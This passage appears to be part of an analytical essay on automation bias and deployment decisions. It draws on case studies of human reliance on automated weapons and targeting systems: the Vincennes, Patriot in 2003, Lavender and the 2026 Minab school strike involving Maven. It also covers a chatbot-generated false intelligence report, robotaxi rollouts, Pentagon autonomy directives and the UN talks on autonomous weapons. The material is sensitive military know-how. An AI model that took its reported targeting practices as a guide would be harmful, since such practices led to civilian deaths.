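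Naturalistic studies record ordinary driving as well as mistakes, but they are far too small to measure crashes. The Volvo and Tesla studies together cover about 20,800 miles. At the American average of one reported crash every 526,000 miles, researchers would expect 0.04 crashes over that distance. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) built a simulation of drivers' glances from 290 occasions when people switched Autopilot off. They explained that researchers must measure how automation changes where people look before they can determine how inattention affects safety. A simulation like theirs could help estimate crash risk, but its results would depend on assumptions about how often the car fails and how quickly drivers respond.

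Tesla has much of the data needed for a better comparison. It could let outside researchers compare the same owners on the same motorways with Autopilot on and off, and also count crashes in which no airbag fired. That would remove most of the differences between roads and drivers, though owners would still choose when to switch Autopilot on.

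## Records of incidents with weapons and targeting systems

Armed forces investigate most of their own accidents and decide how much to publish. The two best-documented cases of misjudged weapon systems are therefore decades old, while accounts of recent cases rely heavily on anonymous officials. As with car crashes, investigations of failures can't show how often people misjudge a machine.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

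On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards it. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracking, displays and control of the ship's weapons. A Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the system's recordings with what the crew had believed:

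| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily, to about 12,000 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Faster, and increasing |
| Transponder | Civilian code | Military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The crew expected an attack and, under stress, unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation.

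Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. This overstates what Aegis did, because it could not tell an airliner from a fighter by radar. It supplied the height, speed and transponder code, and people had to work out what the aircraft was. Some of the crew seem to have misread the height or never checked it, which is different from considering the system's answer and overruling it.

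The airliner's supposed military code also came from the ship's own equipment. An operator had probably left his cursor over the airport after the airliner departed and picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground. The reading was real, but he matched it to the wrong plane. The crew therefore relied too little on the height data and too much on one transponder reading.

The design of the displays made the mistake easier to make. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The inquiry recommended changing this design.

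A nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, also thought it might be an F-14 but judged that it was no threat. Two captains with much the same information reached opposite conclusions, the kind of inconsistency that Premise 3 describes, although Carlson was not in a gun battle at the time.

Will Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), later investigations, including one by Newsweek, blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Newsweek also reported in 1992 that the Vincennes had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters. The Navy's public account had not mentioned this. If Newsweek was right, Rogers's decision to pursue the gunboats created some of the pressure under which he misjudged the airliner.

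### Patriot, 2003

Crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system trusted their software too much early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning to base. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew believed it was heading for them. They had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

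The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't easily compare what they saw with what other units saw. Their training had focused on general threats and done little to help them spot false alarms.

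The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a crew that believes a missile is heading for it has a strong reason not to wait, because a delay could kill them if the classification is right.

The second fatal case involved a misunderstanding about the system's settings. On 2 April, Patriot radars falsely detected a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, a headquarters then told a battery to make its launchers ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as the launchers were available. It hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

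Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot was warned that a radar had locked on to him. He fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but no one was hurt. The warning was accurate, but the pilot wrongly inferred that the radar was hostile.

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It counted nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. With so few real missiles, even a low rate of misclassification can make many alarms false. The Board also found that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed badly and that batteries received too little information from other radars. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This made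 sense for a heavy missile attack, but the crews kept the same habits in Iraq, where many friendly aircraft were flying.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the crews' part in the accidents and wrote about it again in *Patriot Wars* in 2017. The general who asked for his help was worried that crews weren't vigilant and trusted automation uncritically. Hawley traced both problems to earlier decisions by the Army. Tests in the 1980s had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the Army neither fully corrected this nor taught crews how to deal with it. It also automated much of the work without enough thought about what people would still have to do, and it trained crews through routine drills. Hawley argued that supervising such a system takes considerable expertise, much as Bainbridge had predicted in 1983. In Parasuraman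 and Riley's terms, the Army's abuse of automation led to the crews' misuse of Patriot.

### The Army and Navy compared

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems can detect, track and engage targets with little human help, and both have modes that leave more to people. The Army tended to trust the system, with the crew there to monitor it and step in, while the Navy tended to keep people in control. An Aegis captain can decide in advance which threats the system may engage automatically and under what circumstances, and crews expect to make most other decisions themselves.

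Comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis suggests that an organisation's habits influence how its people rely on a machine, even when the machines are similar. It doesn't establish that the Navy's approach is safer. The Vincennes, an Aegis ship, killed 290 people when it shot down an airliner, while the Patriot errors of 2003 killed three. But the death tolls aren't a fair comparison, because an airliner carries far more people than a fighter. Patriot batteries in Iraq also had many more friendly aircraft overhead than most ships do. With so few accidents on either side, chance could explain much of the difference between the two records.

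Crews who keep more control can correct a false classification like the one in Kuwait, but they can also act on a mistaken belief despite having accurate data, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

### Lavender in Gaza

The main account of Lavender, the Israeli system for finding suspected militants, is an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at its peak it listed about 37,000 people.

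According to these officers, the military approved the system's use about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were right. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to make sure the target was a man. Keating repeats the magazine's description of such officers as a "rubber stamp".

If 10% of the whole list was wrong, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there. Checking that the target was a man would have removed very few of them, because male civilians would also pass. However carefully officers did this check, the error rate would have stayed close to 10% unless they also had time to look at other evidence.

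The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also say the reports of approvals within seconds are likely incorrect. They cite Elizabeth Dwoskin's December 2024 investigation for the Washington Post and conclude that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept.

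A confidence threshold is the minimum score that puts a person on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a high threshold produces a list of 10,000 people, 5% of them wrongly included, and a lower one produces a list of 30,000, 10% of them wrongly included. A commander who lowers the threshold raises the number of people wrongly listed from 500 to 3,000 before anyone reviews the list. The review determines how many of those 3,000 remain on it.

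Both accounts could therefore be partly right. The threshold determines how many errors reach the reviewers, and the time they have limits how many they can catch. Officers who spoke to +972 described commanders moving the threshold, and said that in the early weeks of the war the military permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it attacked. The military said that it assessed the expected harm of each strike individually.

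If Kahn and colleagues are right, Lavender is weak evidence of automation bias. Commanders who knew the error rate and accepted it did not overestimate the machine, although they may have given far too little weight to the people it would wrongly list. The experiment in which Israeli personnel approved strikes less readily when software recommended them is consistent with this, because an officer's doubts matter little if the procedure gives him no time to act on them. But outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because Israel has not published the thresholds, the list or the records of how long each approval took.

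### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), an account of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons' Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn*.

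The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* reports that the school had been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, until 2015. Satellite pictures show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base, and that by 2018 it had a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Online maps labelled it as a school, and it had its own website.

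At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, that database dates from the 1980s and still depends largely on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, and the database's replacement was years late.

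Before the war, staff entered the site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and helps commanders choose and coordinate attacks. Through this process, the school became a recommended target for the first day.

A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found in March that the United States was responsible for the deadly strike on an Iranian school. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Officials involved say the investigation has been nearly complete for months. But in October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past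 November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers meant to delay the report's release, and on 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not published the findings. Almost everything known about the findings therefore comes from unnamed officials.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

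### What part did AI play?

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing showed its software was to blame.

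If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, since people took the absence of a warning as reassurance. It was unusual because Maven apparently had no function for giving that warning. In Lee and See's account of trust, a person can know that a system performs well without knowing what its designers built it to do. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already detected some anomalies.

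In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites sources, including former military officials, who blamed the people who compile target lists for failing to record that the building had become a school. A fixed site like this one had probably been on a list for years. The sources thought AI might have prevented the strike, because software can compare old and new satellite pictures in detail. But human reviewers normally have to notice something odd before they request such a comparison, and nobody has established whether anyone did.

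Albergotti wrote in March, months before officials described the fuller investigation, but his explanation of where the false label came from still fits what they later said. It doesn't rule out overreliance on Maven, because people can make a mistake in a record and also wrongly assume that software will catch it.

Senior commanders may have made a third mistake. According to CNN's sources, they bypassed warnings in important databases that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date, and approved strikes for the sake of speed. If so, the people running the operation disregarded warnings from some systems while trusting another to give a warning it was not built to give. The published accounts don't establish that any of the disregarded warnings was about the school.

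The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Several other facts are also missing:

- Nobody outside the investigation knows whether Maven's AI raised the school's priority or merely carried it over from an existing list.
- It is unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence.
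- No published record shows what the last reviewers saw, or how long they spent on this site.
- The official findings may not establish whether a slower review would have caught the mistake.

The first of these matters most for the argument about reliance. If people had already put the school high on their list, AI mainly made the process faster. If Maven moved the school up the list, somebody should have asked why.

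### How much time did people have?

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. An article in War on the Rocks calculates that this left about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target, because staff selected many targets before the war began and several teams can review different targets at once. At the same overall pace, 20 teams could spend almost 29 minutes on each target.

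There is better evidence that people had less time than usual. The officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first strike had left less time to finalise targets. Work on target lists took several minutes with Maven, compared with hours for staff in earlier wars.

Hegseth had also cut most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the school site. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that every top commander whom Hegseth polled in 2025 had advised him to keep the programme intact. A full team might not have saved the school, because its review was not mandatory and its members might have accepted the same label.

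Removing the AI might not have saved the school, because earlier and slower reviews had missed the same error. But Maven and the order for a huge first strike increased the number of targets that American forces could attack before anyone discovered what was wrong with the list. If 1% of targets are mistakes, a force that hits 20 targets a day will make one such mistake every five days, while a force that hits 1,000 a day will make ten on the first day.

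Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies existing procedures. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards. The Defense Intelligence Agency would normally have assessed a strike this serious in detail, but CNN's sources said nobody had started an assessment by early July. An American official said the internal investigation was meant to replace it. Sources told CNN that Central Command had kept the findings from other commanders who were still attacking Iran and could have used them.

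### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says it relies on four anonymous sources.

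Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest summary. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

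The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers are used to treating a report in the standard format as the work of a trained analyst who has weighed the sources. If nothing in the report revealed that its central claim came from a chatbot, they had no reason to ask how accurate the chatbot was. Training people to judge when to trust AI is of little use if they don't know they are relying on it.

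Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. This is plausible, but confirming it would require knowing that the analyst had better evidence and gave it too little weight. The analyst may not have looked for better evidence, which would be closer to complacency. In that case, the remedy would be to require a check of the original documents.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot verify that the report was false. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion.

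According to CNN, people caught the mistake, making this the only recent case here in which a human check is known to have worked. The check came late and may have depended on someone's curiosity. Intelligence experts said that the government had no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. Near misses are also much less likely than missile strikes to become public, so this case doesn't show how often analysts make such mistakes or how often their colleagues catch them.

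### Operator error or an order that left no time?

One way to separate the two is to imagine a careful, well-trained operator in the same position, with the same orders and equipment. If that operator would probably have made the same decision, the main fault lies with whoever set the conditions.

| Case | Time to check | What limited it | What the operator could still have done |
|---|---|---|---|
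| Vincennes | Under four minutes | The approaching aircraft and the fight with the gunboats | Read the height again |
| Tornado | About one minute | What looked like an incoming missile | Wait for the track to change |
| Lavender | About 20 seconds, though this is disputed | The pace of approvals | Very little |
| Minab | Unknown for the final review | The order for a huge first strike | Look for the site on a public map |
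| Chinese ship | Unknown | Unknown | Ask where the claim came from |

A different officer might well have done better on the Vincennes, since Carlson judged the same aircraft correctly from another ship. But no officer could investigate a suspected militant's life in the 20 seconds per approval reported by +972. If that account is accurate, calling the approvals "human error" would mainly protect the people who designed the procedure.

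A careful person could have found the school in Minab with an internet search, so the mistake was avoidable. If each search took five minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take one person about 83 hours, or ten people a little over eight. Many military sites don't appear on public maps, and some would need much longer. Even so, a force preparing a campaign of this size had time for basic searches. If nobody made one, the most likely reason is that no procedure required it, and an individual reviewer could not have fixed that for the whole list.

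These cases strongly support Premise 2, that safe use depends on people choosing well when to rely on machines. They support Premise 3 less directly. Some operators judged badly, but commanders and ministers had often already made their own judgements about how much time, staff and information the operators would have.

### From recommendations to armed robots

Lavender, Maven and the analyst's chatbot are decision-support systems, and none of them selected and attacked a target by itself. At Minab, people had approved the building as a target before the Tomahawks flew to it, although Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Patriot in automatic mode is much closer to an armed robot, but its record is more than 20 years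 old.

False data would cause trouble for either kind of system. An autonomous weapon set to attack all military targets inside a boundary would destroy a school if its map still marked the site as a base. A weapon with good cameras might recognise a playground and hold its fire, but only if its designers had programmed it to look for signs that the map was wrong.

Someone also has to decide how certain an autonomous weapon's software must be before it fires. This threshold would matter more than Lavender's, because a Lavender reviewer could in principle still remove a name after commanders had set the threshold. No one reviews an autonomous weapon's decision before it fires, so an error in the threshold directly affects the attack.

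The evidence about approving individual recommendations applies less well to weapons that attack without asking an officer to approve each target. The officer cannot rubber-stamp individual targets, because she decides whether to rely on the weapon earlier, when she activates it for a particular place and time without seeing the targets. She also loses the interval between recommendation and attack, which is when officials discovered that the report about the Chinese ship was false.

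## Documents on who decides to deploy, and why

Before an operator has to judge a machine, someone else has decided that it is ready for use. Company statements, regulators' files, military directives and treaty drafts record many of these decisions, often with the reasons people gave before they knew the outcome. But organisations choose what to write down, and a sensible written reason does not prove that anyone weighed the evidence well.

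### Three companies and one problem

In the autumn of 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees outside the project for the motorway part of their commutes. According to the project's monthly report for October 2015, the volunteers promised in writing to watch the road at all times and knew a camera was filming them. One still turned round at 65 mph to look for a laptop on the back seat. John Krafcik, who later ran the project as Waymo, told Reuters in 2017 that the company had also filmed people putting on make-up and one person napping at 56 mph.

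Google considered adding features to keep drivers alert, but then dropped the product and set out to build cars that needed no driver. The software worked well enough that people stopped watching it while it still needed supervision. Holding back cost Google fairly little, because it made its money from advertising and had no cars to sell. The public probably lost little too, because there is little sign in the insurance data that partial automation prevents crashes.

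Cruise had more to lose by waiting, because General Motors had told investors to expect $1 billion in revenue from it in 2025. On 10 August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department objected that robotaxis had obstructed its crews more than 50 times that year. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet in the city.

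On 2 October, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and stopped, then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet because its software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Officials said that Cruise had shown them video only up to the first stop. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a bad internet connection and had never mentioned the dragging aloud. It also found that senior managers had been fixated on correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the original collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

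Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car to monitor it. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the monitors were an extra precaution for the first few months and that he expected to remove them by the end of the year. On 22 January 2026 he announced the first rides without them. The company's head of AI software said a few cars without monitors would join the monitored fleet and that their share would grow.

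A gradual start is sensible, but a date is not a safety criterion, and Tesla published no crash rate that its cars had to achieve first. Two weeks earlier, Musk had written that safe unsupervised driving would need about 10 billion miles of training data, which Tesla had not yet collected. He may have meant driving everywhere, and a small part of Austin is easier. But the public evidence was thin even for Austin. The fleet had driven nearly all of its miles with monitors. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, it would have had to drive about twice as far as it had, with no reported crashes, to show that it matched the human rate, and Tesla had already reported 14. Tesla may have had better evidence that it did not make public.

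Removing a monitor can be reasonable. Google's trial gave reason to distrust bored supervisors, and Waymo had to remove its drivers at some point. Waiting can also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect. In most of their scenarios, early release saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. But this result assumes that the cars really are 10% safer. A company that overestimates the safety of its cars could do harm by releasing them early, and the Cruise crash suggests that it could also lose the public's permission to continue.

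### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban them or require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service explains in its primer on the policy that people can meet the judgment requirement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it by hand.

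The 2023 text has several more specific requirements:

- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before forces receive them. Each panel consists of two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
- Testers must establish that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it.
- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. Otherwise it must stop or ask for further instructions.
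- Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and see what state it is in.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised defences that protect ships and bases from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

As written, this fits the theory of good reliance decisions well, because it calls for evidence from the conditions in which forces will use the weapon and limits how far a mistake can spread. But the reviewers still have to decide what "appropriate" means. Congress has required yearly reports on approvals and deployments since the end of 2024, but even a full list of approvals would not show how hard the reviewers looked for problems.

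A presidential memo in June 2026 called for an updated version of the directive to account for AI's growing capabilities, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the memo allowed 90 days, so the deadline fell in September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the revision. The definitions may change as well as the safeguards. Tan (2026) says in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

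### The push for speed in 2026

Other American documents from 2026 more clearly favor fast deployment. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that Hegseth ordered the department in January to become "AI-first". His strategy memo treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than using AI that is imperfectly aligned with its users' intentions. It sets a goal to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and creates a board that can waive internal rules that hinder this.

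Thirty days is very little time to learn where a model fails. Each new version also makes some evidence about the previous one outdated, as Zhao and colleagues pointed out for cars. The goal makes more sense for office software than for choosing targets, but the memo covers both.

In April the Pentagon quietly revised its doctrine on targeting. According to Bloomberg, the new text anticipates that people will go from initiating each action to monitoring AI systems that initiate it. It says the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI may force the United States to adopt completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for what happens in their area.

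These instructions can conflict. A person who monitors actions that software has already begun has less time than one who approves them beforehand, and the laboratory evidence suggests she will miss failures. If she is only warned against over-reliance, she still doesn't know how much checking is enough or whether she may slow the attack to do it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement describes present practice, but the doctrine's new chapter concerns the future.

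Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November, under which the Pentagon is to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command in initial operation by 1 October. Creating such a command normally takes an act of Congress, but the memo allows the defence secretary to delegate his existing powers if Congress hasn't passed one in time.

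The memo defines the command's mission as rapidly building and sustaining cheap unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them. The statement, as Vincent quotes it, includes no goal for testing or for avoiding wrongful attacks. This is weak evidence of neglect, because mission statements are short and the directive still applies. But what the first commander will have to report on matters, because officers can count drones delivered by October much more easily than wrongful attacks prevented by better testing.

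### When the maker says no

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an American AI company, was partly about Premise 1. According to AP, Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the technology in any way it considered lawful. Anthropic sued after Trump moved to end the government's use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and Hegseth tried to have the company classed as a risk to the military's supply chain.

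Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough for weapons that operate without human involvement. He did not oppose them in principle, and wrote that they might one day be critical to national defence. The Pentagon replied that it didn't want such weapons either, but that no company should dictate its operational decisions.

Each side had a reasonable point. A maker usually knows more about its model's failures than a buyer does, and a carmaker that restricts a feature to motorways is doing something similar. But a company isn't accountable to voters for the country's defence, and it has its own reputation and business to protect. The directive's tests are supposed to determine whether a weapon is reliable enough, regardless of what its supplier thinks. Anthropic's clause would have mattered most if those tests were rushed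 or waived.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says British officials are considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets. One official said Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". The Ministry of Defence's published 2022 policy was already looser than the rule under debate. It called for "context-appropriate human involvement", which could mean setting a weapon's operating limits in advance.

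The official gave a reason Britain might be at a disadvantage, but didn't show that removing the human would make British attacks more effective. That depends on how good the software is and what the person was contributing. Semafor reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Without autonomy, those drones would often miss, so the case for it is much stronger there than it would be for an attack with a working link and an hour to spare.

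### What the UN talks agreed

Countries discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. After three years of work, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) adopted a report dated 4 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* calls the text non-binding and says Washington sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

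The Dutch chair summarised the result the following week at the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to an automatic transcript, the chair said the report requires "control and human judgement" to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people are to exercise them. It also includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

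The order of those words, which an earlier draft gave as "human judgement and control", mattered to the delegates. Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to another UN transcript. Türkiye's delegate said in a UN transcript that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control at every phase. Russia wanted each state to decide the form of control for itself. The consensus therefore leaves a lot of room for one country to approve a weapon that another would consider uncontrolled.

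The chair explained that the definition covers any system capable of selecting and attacking targets, whatever its designers intended it for. A system is still covered if a person specifies the category of target. For example, a drone is covered if an officer sends it to destroy any tanks it finds, because it chooses among them, but apparently not if she has identified one particular formation of tanks herself.

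A December 2025 draft of the agreement, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), includes a clause on measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It's unclear whether the adopted report kept the clause, because neither the chair's summary of the report nor the list of deletions in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) mentions it. Even if the clause survived, almost any level of effort would satisfy the words "as much as possible".

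The deletions that Human Rights Watch does list may matter more. The final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. A few weeks earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had defended those requirements in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) as essential to making human control meaningful. The theory supports the ICRC here, because a commander cannot calibrate her trust in a weapon without knowing how reliable it is where she means to use it, and an instruction to exercise judgement won't give her that information.

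The ICRC also wanted two limits that the draft lacked: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule confining other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It illustrated the danger with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day but is carrying ordinary passengers again when the weapon strikes. Restricting targets this way would leave fewer judgments for the software or the commander to get wrong. It would also rule out some lawful attacks, which is presumably one reason states resisted it.

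The CCW's members then held a conference from 16 to 20 November. By September, 76 states, including a majority of the members, had backed negotiations on a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Seven countries proposed starting negotiations, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), so the delegates postponed the question of a treaty.

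### Why a rival's speed makes checking expensive

All these decisions involve competition. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), a think tank report from the Global Challenges Foundation, says that when one armed force uses AI to decide faster, its adversaries build similar systems to keep up, which leaves everybody less time for human judgement. An army that spends two minutes on a check loses almost nothing if its enemy needs an hour to react, but it may lose the battle if the enemy needs only three minutes.

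A simple model shows how this can leave both sides worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two similar armies are fighting, and each can either check its targets carefully or attack as soon as its software finds them. These are one army's own losses:

| | The enemy checks | The enemy does not check |
|---|---|---|
| The army checks | 10 | 20 |
| The army does not check | 5 | 14 |

Whatever the enemy does, the army loses less by not checking. The enemy has the same choice, so neither checks and each loses 14, although each would have lost only 10 if both had checked. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The losses in the table don't include the civilians killed in unchecked attacks, because neither army is counting them.

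An agreement could help both armies, but each would have to trust the other to keep it. Compliance would be harder to check than a count of missiles, because inspectors can't easily tell whether a drone waits for a person's approval, and a software update could remove that step overnight. Narrow promises are still possible. Keating points to the 2024 statement in which the United States and China agreed not to give AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons. But that agreement didn't require either side to give up much that it wanted, and an agreement on drones would.

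The model's result also depends on the numbers put into it. If unchecked attacks often hit the army's own troops or waste scarce missiles, an army does better by checking, whatever the enemy does. Armies that overestimate their software could then be cutting their checks without gaining an advantage.

Militaries have serious reasons to want speed. A crew that stops to deliberate when a missile is about to hit its ship will probably die. Delay can also kill civilians, because an artillery battery that escapes when an approval takes too long may shell a town an hour later. A country that checks scrupulously does not protect anybody if it loses to one that doesn't. Speed can even allow more checking, if software assembles the intelligence and leaves people time to examine it. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help catch errors, for example by comparing targets with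 public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review.

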